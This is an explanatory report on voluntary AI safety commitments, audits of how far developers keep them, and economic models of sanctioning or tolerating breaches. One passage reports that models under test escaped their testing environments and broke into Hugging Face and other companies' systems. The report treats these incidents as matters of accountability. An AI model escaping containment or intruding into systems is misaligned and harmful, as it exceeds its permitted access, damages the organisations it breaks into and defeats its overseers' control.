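# Tolerating or Sanctioning Breaches of Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

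## Voluntary AI safety commitments and what can follow a breach

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that an AI developer was free not to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Since 2023 the largest developers have made several, to governments and to the public, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting test results. They have often kept these promises only in part. Suppose a developer misses a deadline it promised to meet for publishing its safety policy. The government that obtained the promise can punish the developer, but because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer may leave and stop doing whatever it was still doing under it. If the government lets the breach pass, the developer stays, but it and every other company watching may conclude that the promise was empty.

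A breach, or non-compliance, is a failure to keep a commitment in full and on time. A sanction is any penalty that someone deliberately imposes for a breach, from public criticism to loss of benefits, fines or expulsion. Tolerance means knowing of a breach and choosing not to sanction it, or to postpone the sanction. Exit is a party's withdrawal from a commitment, code or agreement. A signatory is a company or other party that has formally joined one.

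### The main commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), include red-teaming (testing in which people try to make a system misbehave), security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and public reports on significant new models. The companies intended to follow them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them only a first step towards binding obligations. Some of the commitments involved outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted that they did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Ee and O'Brien (2023) noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that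 the companies had not explained how red-team results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious problem in testing and release the model anyway without clearly breaking its commitments.

The British and South Korean governments secured a more demanding promise from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does if it finds them. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds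 they set themselves. The full text, in AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows them to change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons. They may also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

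Some developers had started publishing frameworks in September 2023, well before the Seoul summit. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve include some provision for accountability, usually oversight by the company's own bodies and sometimes by outsiders. All twelve also provide for updates to the policy, so a company can change its own commitments.

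The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. The European Commission explained that the code itself "does not impose obligations"; the obligations come from the Act, which the Commission can enforce with fines from 2 August 2026. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies and organisations that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

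The most recent of the main commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). The leaders of six companies signed it alongside President Trump and promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

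| Commitment | Who promised | To whom | Consequence of breach in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven US companies at first | US government | None |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | British and South Korean governments | None |
| Companies' own safety frameworks, since September 2023 | Twelve developers by December 2025 | The public | Mostly oversight inside the company; no outside penalty among the common elements that METR lists |
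| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | 21 full signatories, and xAI for one chapter | European Commission | None of its own; fines under the AI Act for breaking the legal duties behind the code |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six US companies | US government | None |

All five are soft law, which means rules or promises that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding in themselves. A legislature can later attach a penalty to breaking such a promise, as California has done with safety frameworks. Since January 2026 its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company still chooses most of what goes into its framework, but if it ignores the framework after publishing it, it breaks Californian law as well as its promise.

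### Kinds of breach

A missed deadline is the easiest breach to see. Six of the original Seoul signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are absent from METR's list of companies with a framework, ten months after the date by which they had promised to publish one. They may have published something that METR did not count, so their absence suggests lateness but does not prove it. A breach is much harder to identify when the promise has no date. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that the Accord's signatories agreed on dates for their main steps only in December 2026, so nobody could have pointed to a missed deadline before then.

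Partial fulfilment is harder to judge because people can disagree about whether the developer did enough. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such dispute. In May 2026 OpenAI published a policy under which it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of human control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to any of the major models it released afterwards. OpenAI had tested those models under an older policy, which the Midas Project argued does not cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident that it complied with the law and that the older policy remained the foundation of its approach. The dispute is largely about whether work done under one policy can count as work promised under another.

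Outsiders cannot verify some failures. The Seoul exception for commercially sensitive information has this effect wherever a company relies on it, although the company should still share the details with its home government or other trusted parties. Sometimes even the terms are secret. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews the most advanced models, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Outsiders who do not know what the developers agreed to cannot tell whether they are keeping to it.

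A developer can also rewrite the promise. The Seoul wording permits this if the company publishes its reasons, so a company can drop the part the public was relying on and still keep to the letter of what it signed. Whether to treat a rewrite as a breach is a matter of judgement. Timing seems the best guide, because a company that loosens a rule shortly before the old rule would have stopped it gets the same result as one that breaks the rule.

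Accidents raise a different difficulty. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed intrusions by their own models, all of which KTVU listed in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Presumably none of the companies wanted this to happen. Whether an accident is a breach depends on what the company promised. The 2023 commitment to red-team models is a promise of effort, and a company can make the effort and still suffer an accident. In the Accord, by contrast, companies undertook to "ensure" that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, in the wording that The Western Journal quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is closer to a promise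 of results, and an intrusion after the signing would be hard to square with it however careful the company had been. (The incidents above all came before the Accord.)

Withdrawing from a commitment may or may not breach it. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), signatories of the EU code may withdraw at any time, so leaving breaks no rule. The 2023 and Seoul texts contain no withdrawal procedure. A company could announce that it was leaving or just stop doing what it had promised, and an unannounced exit would be hard for outsiders to tell from a series of missed deadlines.

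### Tolerance, ignorance and forgiveness

People can tolerate a breach only if they know about it. Google's models broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Anyone who first learned of the intrusions in September had not been tolerating them over the summer. Other developers can't easily tell whether a government is tolerating a breach, because it does nothing in public whether it has not noticed the breach, has decided to overlook it, or is asking questions in private.

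Forgiveness comes after repair. The developer does late what it should have done on time, and the responder then waives or lifts the sanction. Someone who tolerates a breach doesn't require a repair first, though they may hope for one. OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack could have been a case for forgiveness. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued it in November, complaining among other things that OpenAI had not answered his office's detailed questions about at least 80 incidents. Whatever the merits of the suit, it is hard to forgive a breach without being able to inspect the repair.

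### Who can respond, and how

The government that obtained the commitment is the obvious one to respond to a breach. It can ask the company privately what happened, agree on a new deadline, criticise the company in public or propose a law. It usually cannot fine the company, because the commitment does not provide for fines.

A regulator with other powers can do more by finding a law that the same conduct may have broken. Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to his office, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. If that was untrue, the assurance is evidence that the company misled people, whether or not it was binding.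 No court had tested these claims when Bonta filed the suit, and OpenAI objected that he was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices.

Outside evaluators often know the most about a breach but are badly placed to punish it. They can publish their findings or refuse to vouch for a company, but they need its permission to examine its unreleased models, and sometimes they need its funding. Under the Accord, each company works with its own external auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Auditors have a reason to soften their reports if they expect criticism to lose them the work.

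Customers can switch to another developer. A large customer can also write a safety promise into its contract, and the promise then binds the developer, at least towards that customer.

Fellow signatories have their own reason to object to a breach, since a company that keeps an expensive promise is at a disadvantage to one that does not. They also have places to raise it. Four of the seven companies in the 2023 commitments founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, within days of making them; signatories of the EU code have a taskforce, which the Commission's AI Office chairs; and the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But competitors that jointly discipline one another run a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House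 Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Watchdog groups such as the Midas Project can only publicise their complaints and hope that someone with more power takes them up. SB 53 makes that more likely in California, because a complaint about a safety framework may now also concern an offence.

The possible responses, from mildest to harshest, are roughly a private inquiry, an agreed date for repair, public criticism, closer scrutiny, loss of benefits, a formal investigation, a lawsuit or fine, and expulsion. Escalation means responding more severely when a breach continues or recurs. A responder can also announce a grace period during which it will not punish breaches, as the Commission did for the first year of the EU code. Expulsion is an odd last step for a voluntary arrangement because it leaves the developer where quitting would have, so it hurts the developer only if membership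 was worth something.

### Leverage and background threat

Membership is worth something because of leverage, which is whatever the responding side can grant or withhold that the other side values. Conditionality means making such a benefit depend on stated conditions. The EU code shows both. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code, and promises them less paperwork and more predictability as a result. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's point by point, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission applies the condition chapter by chapter, so xAI gets the easier treatment on safety but has to prove its compliance on copyright and transparency by other means.

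The background threat is the law, or the prospect of law, that a party faces if it leaves the voluntary arrangement or the arrangement fails. In Europe, a company that withdraws from the code is still subject to the AI Act. In the United States, the threat behind the Accord is less definite. Its signatories accepted only that it may make sense to turn their promises into law over time, and the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. But Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that contains many of the Accord's principles, and several states have passed laws of their own.

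The effect of such a threat depends on its credibility, meaning how strongly a party believes that a threatened sanction or promised reward will follow. A developer considering leaving the Accord today would probably not worry much about a new federal statute. It would have more reason to worry about the Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general of California, whose powers do not depend on whether the developer stays.

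## Audits of how far AI developers keep their commitments

Several groups have tried to assess how well AI developers have kept their promises, but they have had to rely mostly on what the developers publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments fill only three pages and rarely make clear what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes/no indicators, each taken from a passage of the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the passage describes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only material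 that the companies had released by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That is a lot of disagreement for yes/no questions, and the team attributed it largely to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

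The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so the two-month difference probably explains little of the gap. The researchers suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments. This is plausible, because the first group was mostly leading model developers, while the second included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is not model development. If so, the gap is weak evidence of how seriously either group took its promise.

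Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. That average counts Palantir, a data analysis company, as a zero. In their detailed tables, the researchers instead give Palantir full marks because, as far as they know, it does not develop frontier models. With only sixteen companies in the audit, this one change raises the average to 23%. The same kind of default inflates the best result, 92% for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content. Half the companies had no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them the points automatically.

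### Silence and breach

One indicator for weight security covers the companies' promise to establish "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for detecting staff who try to steal or leak the weights. To score 1, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic scored 1 because its safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Meta scored 0 because it had said it intended to set one up but had given no evidence of doing so. Nvidia and Salesforce offer such services to customers, but scored 0 because neither clearly says that it uses them to protect its own AI. The researchers found no evidence from OpenAI, and none from Amazon that concerned its main model, Nova.

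Amazon probably has some way of detecting dishonest employees but has not described it publicly in connection with Nova. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and seven of the eight commitments do not require companies to publish any. Companies have a fair reason not to reveal how they catch insiders, and they may lack permission to disclose what they have shared with a government or another company. A company that scores zero on this indicator may therefore not have breached its commitment. Anthropic's score of 1 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on Anthropic's own description and does not show whether the programme works.

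A company's silence is better evidence of a breach when the promised measure only works if people know about it. The companies promised bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Outsiders can't respond to a reward they have never heard of, so the eight companies that scored zero on this commitment probably had nothing that would satisfy it. Under the commitment on public reporting, failing to publish is itself a breach. Only five of the sixteen companies got the point for reporting their safety evaluations. The researchers still had to decide how strict to be. Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results for their main models, but scored zero because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

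Other assessors have judged the same promises differently. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its bounty because OpenAI had expanded it to include model issues. OpenAI may have changed the programme in between, or the assessors may have disagreed about what it covered. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the commitment's wording was so vague that a bounty excluding many model problems would still arguably comply.

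A company can also score 1 while acting against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To treat every company alike, the researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. As a result, the scores are probably too high for some companies, while the zeros for silence are unfair to others.

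### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. It gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Jimmy Pham, its programme manager, called on governments and civil society to keep companies from benefiting from the reputation a safety promise brings without following through on it.

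METR asked only whether a company had published a framework. Its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, apparently compiled in early 2025, includes ten of the original sixteen signatories, though one of them, xAI, had published only a draft. These ten overlap with the ten that fell short of their commitments. Meta, for example, had a framework, but The Midas Project counted it among the companies that had not done everything they promised.

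The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, later assessed several of the same signatories in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Original Seoul signatories | METR's list, early 2025 | METR's comparison, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Framework | Framework | Framework |
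| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft, Naver | Framework | Framework | Not assessed |
| xAI | Draft | Framework | Framework |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | None | None | None |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None | None | Not assessed |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | None | Not assessed |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for AI on its devices only | None | Not assessed |

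xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework at some point before METR's comparison of December 2025. METR looked for nine common elements and found six of them in xAI's. The missing three were conditions for halting development, a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and a schedule for the tests. The first of these matters most, because the Seoul promise on risk thresholds covers developing a model as well as releasing it. Amazon, Cohere and Naver also had no conditions for halting development, by METR's count. Four of the ten original signatories with a framework had therefore left out a central part of what they had promised.

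METR credited xAI with conditions for halting deployment, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. xAI may have revised its framework between the two assessments. METR and the reviewers could also have disagreed about the same text, because METR was recording whether an element appears in a framework, while the reviewers were judging whether it would have any effect.

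Mistral and Z.ai had still not published a framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the index's approach penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because their business customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This may be a good objection to some of the grades, but Mistral had promised to publish a safety policy, and a company can do that while also releasing its weights.

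### Company grades in 2026

For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. On safety frameworks alone, the grades ran from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

These grades measure companies against absolute standards of good practice, not against their own promises. The experts graded Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, in the same way as the signatories. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, a grade the institute attributes largely to the Chinese regulations they work under. The index separately records whether each company signed at Seoul and what it has done since. It lists the frameworks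 of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's entry is based on the company's own answer to a survey, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

How high the grades are also depends on who gives them. Axios pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. A less concerned panel might have given Bs instead of Cs. The ranking of the companies seems more reliable. Wang and colleagues used a different method and evidence from eighteen months earlier, and they also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. But those companies also publish a great deal about their safety work, which raises their scores under both methods.

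Changes between editions are hard to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth of eight companies in the previous edition, with a grade in the D range. In July 2026 it came seventh of nine with an F. xAI may have become less careful. But for the first time it also did not return the institute's survey, so the experts had less information, and the institute had added two indicators and one panel member. A lower grade can therefore reflect a company's failure to disclose information, as can a zero from Wang and colleagues.

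### Rewritten promises

If a company avoids a breach by changing its policy, an audit that compares its conduct with the current policy will not detect this. The Future of Life Institute's index report does cover such changes, and it finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold.

In the clearest case, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy until version 3 took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already added a clause in 2025 that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival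 releases a high-risk system.

Audits show very little of how developers have weakened their commitments. METR's comparison of December 2025 includes OpenAI among the eight developers that set conditions for halting development, although OpenAI's policy already had a clause under which a competitor's behaviour might loosen those conditions. The entry is correct, because the conditions exist, but a reader could not learn about the clause from it. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented in the same report in which it criticises Anthropic for dropping the pledge. Both statements can be true, because a company can carry out all of a policy after removing the hardest part. In principle, a company could even raise its compliance score by deleting the promises it was not keeping. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both before and after the change. Improvements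 elsewhere may have made up for the lost pledge, but the published grades do not allow anyone to check.

Companies justify conditional promises by pointing to competition. Google DeepMind wrote in its early 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every developer of similarly dangerous systems applies them, so whether it adopted them might depend on what other developers did. The argument is stronger for a pause than for most safeguards. If one careful developer stops while the others carry on, dangerous models may arrive only slightly later, and from less careful companies. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would stop at the same time and on terms that everyone could verify.

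The panel was not persuaded, and its members called the changes a "moving goalpost" and argued that they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, complained on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies had once promised to release systems only with appropriate safety measures and now planned to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so." The institute also objected that no company had committed to move first, and that the proposals for a joint pause did not specify what would trigger or end it, or who would decide.

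The companies' argument deserves some weight, because a pause by one company might well achieve little. But Anthropic already had serious rivals when it published the first version of its policy in 2023, so it can hardly claim that competition surprised it. A pledge to pause also matters most in a close race, when the temptation to continue is greatest, and Anthropic has now released itself from its pledge in that situation. Outsiders might notice whether a company has paused, but they would struggle to judge whether it has a significant lead, because that depends on what its competitors have not yet released. And when several leading developers each make their caution depend on the others, any one that relaxes its rules gives the rest a reason to do the same.

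Auditors could partly address this by keeping every version of a framework and grading each new one against the last. They could also check whether the company had published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul commitments require. A company that loosened a rule would then at least lose marks that year.

### What the audits cannot compare

Each audit records what companies had made public by a certain date, so it can miss a delay that ended before that date, such as Google's delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

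None of the audits has a proper comparison group either. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's co-authors, said in MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) that it was not clear whether the companies would have taken the same measures without any commitments. The later scores give some grounds for that doubt, because the only part of the public-reporting commitment that all sixteen companies satisfied was describing what their models can do, which they also do to sell them.

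Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign at Seoul. Alibaba scored 0.87 out of 4.3 overall in the index, almost the same as Z.ai and higher than xAI and Mistral, three companies that did sign. So signing did not guarantee a better score. But Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese companies under Chinese regulation, which makes them a poor guide to what the signatories would have done if they had never signed.

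The audits provide even less evidence about the effect of sanctions. The White House commitments carried no penalty for any of the sixteen companies, yet the companies' scores ranged from 13% to 83%. The lack of a penalty cannot explain why OpenAI scored so much higher than Apple, because it applied to both. It might explain why the average was only 52%, but no similar companies had made the same commitments and faced a penalty for breaking them, so researchers have no comparison group to test this.

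The aftermath of the Seoul deadline is no more conclusive. xAI finished its framework late, Mistral and Z.ai had still published nothing by June 2026, and the commitments provided no penalty for any of them. The law may have played a part, since the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies, including xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. This fits the idea that companies respond to a background threat when a promise alone is not enough. But the companies' models also became much more capable over the same months, which would have given them a reason to revise their frameworks anyway. To separate the effect of tolerance from the effects of law and technology, researchers would need many similar breaches, only some of which were sanctioned. The AI industry has so far had too few developers and too few sanctions for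 that comparison.

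## Formal models of tolerance when the firm can leave

There are few sanctions to compare, so anyone deciding how to treat a breach must reason partly from models. A model can show which facts make a sanction work or backfire, although it cannot predict what a particular developer will do.

### How large a sanction a firm will accept

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, gave economists their standard way of thinking about deterrence. The public decides how much to spend on catching offenders and how severely to punish them. An offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so a firm complies when complying costs less than this expected punishment. A rare large fine can deter as well as a frequent small one, so an authority can save on inspectors by raising fines. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*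 that, because enforcement costs money, there is an optimal amount of crime, at which society's total loss is smallest. Some tolerance can therefore make sense even when offenders cannot leave.

A signatory to a voluntary commitment can leave, so it stays only while it is at least as well off inside as outside. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. The following example, written for this report with invented numbers, combines the constraint with Becker's rule. "Regulator" means anyone who can respond to a breach, including a government with no formal powers over the firm.

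- V is what membership is worth to the firm.
- L is what being outside costs it.
- c is what complying costs it.
- p is the probability that the regulator detects a breach.
- F is the sanction.

A firm that complies gets V − c. A firm that breaches gets V if the regulator misses the breach, and V − F if the regulator catches it and the firm pays the sanction F. A firm that leaves gets −L. A caught firm therefore pays only if V − F is at least −L, which requires F to be at most V + L, and leaves if F is larger.

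If V = 4, L = 2 and c = 5, the largest usable sanction is 6. The firm complies if the expected sanction, pF, is at least 5, so even with the largest sanction the regulator has to detect at least five in six breaches.

If the regulator detects only half of all breaches, the expected sanction is 3 and the firm breaches. Under Becker's rule, the regulator would double the fine to 12 to raise the expected sanction to 6. But a firm facing a fine of 12 would leave instead and lose 6, so its expected loss from a breach would still be only 3. The higher fine adds no deterrence, and it drives out a firm that would have paid a fine of 6 and stayed. A regulator in a voluntary arrangement therefore can't make up for poor detection with harsh penalties, and the weakness of the existing audits is a bigger problem than it would be under ordinary law.

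If complying instead costs 7, the firm gets −3 from complying and −2 from leaving, so it never complies, even if the regulator detects every breach. It stays and breaches while enforcement is weak, and leaves if enforcement becomes serious. To get compliance, the regulator has to change V, L or c first. If a credible threat of legislation against outsiders raised L from 2 to 4, the largest usable sanction would be 8, and the firm would comply if the regulator detected at least seven breaches in eight. Technical help that lowered the cost of compliance could also work, as could a benefit available only to members.

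A law that applies equally to members and outsiders doesn't raise L, because the firm faces it whether it stays or leaves. But if the firm expects to pay 2 under that law for the same conduct, complying saves it 2, which lowers the net cost of complying from 7 to 5. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to a penalty of this kind.

V can also shrink over time. A company gets much of the good publicity on the day it signs, and keeps that publicity if it leaves later. By the time of a breach, the benefits it would lose by leaving may be worth much less than those that attracted it to sign, which would reduce the largest usable sanction.

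### When exit is a reason to tolerate

Suppose the regulator has caught a breach and must decide how to respond. The numbers are again invented. The harm to the public is 1 if the firm complies, 3 if it stays and keeps breaching, and 6 if it leaves, because it then drops the safety measures it was still taking. Tolerating the breach adds 1 to the harm, because other firms learn they can breach too.

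Tolerating the breach therefore causes harm of 3 + 1 = 4. A sanction makes the firm leave with some probability x and otherwise makes it comply, so the expected harm is 6x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 5x. This is more than 4 only if x is above 0.6, so a regulator with these numbers should impose the sanction even if it thinks the firm is slightly more likely to leave than to stay.

The threshold changes with the assumptions:

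| Harm if the firm complies | Harm if it breaches inside | Harm if it leaves | Extra harm from the lesson to others | Sanctioning is worse if the chance of exit is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 80% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Never worse |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 1 | About 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 1 | About 92% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | Never worse |

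All these figures assume that a sanctioned firm complies if it stays. If it instead pays the fine and carries on as before, the threshold with the original numbers drops from 60% to about 33%, so the sanction is much harder to justify.

The last three rows describe a very dangerous breach, which creates a 1% chance of a disaster that would do harm of 10,000, so the expected harm is 100. Whether to sanction it depends on how much more dangerous the firm becomes by leaving. If it becomes twice as dangerous outside, the threshold is about 50%, lower than in the original example. If leaving raises the chance of disaster only from 1% to 1.1%, the regulator should impose the sanction unless exit is almost certain. If the firm would do the same dangerous thing inside or outside, keeping it inside achieves nothing. So a very large harm does not by itself determine whether to sanction, but it favours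 a sanction by making it more important to stop other firms from copying the breach.

Irreversible harm is a stronger reason not to tolerate a breach. A regulator that overlooks a late safety report can wait a month and impose a sanction if the report still hasn't appeared. But if a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, the regulator has to act before publication, because anyone can copy the weights afterwards. A later fine may deter other companies but can't undo the release. Exit can also be hard to reverse, for instance if a government loses access to a developer's unreleased models and never regains it. The regulator then has to compare two permanent losses and can't delay its decision to see what happens.

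In practice, the regulator doesn't know what the firm would lose by leaving. Suppose it knows only that V + L lies between 4 and 10, and considers every value equally likely. A sanction of 5 then has a one in six chance of driving the firm out, and a sanction of 9 has a five in six chance. With a threshold of 60%, the regulator should impose the sanction of 5 rather than tolerate the breach, but should tolerate it if the only alternative is the sanction of 9. It shouldn't reject all sanctions just because the harshest one would probably drive the firm out.

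Firms have a reason to bluff because the regulator doesn't know what they would lose by leaving. A firm that would lose 6 can escape a sanction of 5 if it convinces the regulator that it would lose only 3. Regulators should therefore give more weight to what a firm would lose by leaving than to what it says about leaving. A regulator that decides case by case is especially easy to bluff, because firms know that it will back down when exit looks likely. Aid donors have had similar trouble carrying out their threats.

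### Closer inspection after a breach

Winston Harrington, an environmental economist, proposed a way to get compliance from fines too small to deter anyone on their own. His model addresses a puzzle in American environmental law described in *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999). The Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the penalty a pursued firm could expect was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied a significant part of the time.

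In Harrington's *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988), the regulator divides firms into two groups. In the lenient group, it punishes a breach lightly or not at all, but moves any firm it catches into the strict group. In the strict group, it imposes the full fine for a breach, but lets a firm it finds complying return to the lenient group. A firm in the strict group therefore has reason to comply both to avoid the fine and to gain a chance of returning to the lenient group, where a breach brings little or no penalty.

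An invented example shows how much the second reason can add. Complying costs 5 a year, the fine is 6, and the regulator inspects half the firms each year. With only one group, the expected fine is 3, so no firm complies. Now the regulator creates two groups, still inspects half the firms in each, and doesn't fine breaches in the lenient group. One inspection is enough to move a firm from either group to the other. Each firm values money next year at 90% of money now.

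A firm that breaches in the lenient group and complies in the strict group has an even chance of being in either group next year, whichever group it is in now. Being in the strict group therefore costs it 5 more than being in the lenient group, which is this year's cost of complying. Complying in the strict group saves the firm an expected fine of 3 and gives it a one-in-two chance of moving to the lenient group, which is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The total of 5.25 is slightly more than the cost of complying, so the firm complies in the strict group. It breaches in the lenient group and spends half its time in each, so the regulator has raised compliance from zero to 50% without any firm paying a fine.

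The regulator cannot raise compliance much further in this example. The maximum is about 56%. Inspecting the lenient group more would send firms to the strict group more often, but it would also make returning to the lenient group less valuable. Once the regulator inspects more than about 64% of the lenient group, firms in the strict group stop trying to get out.

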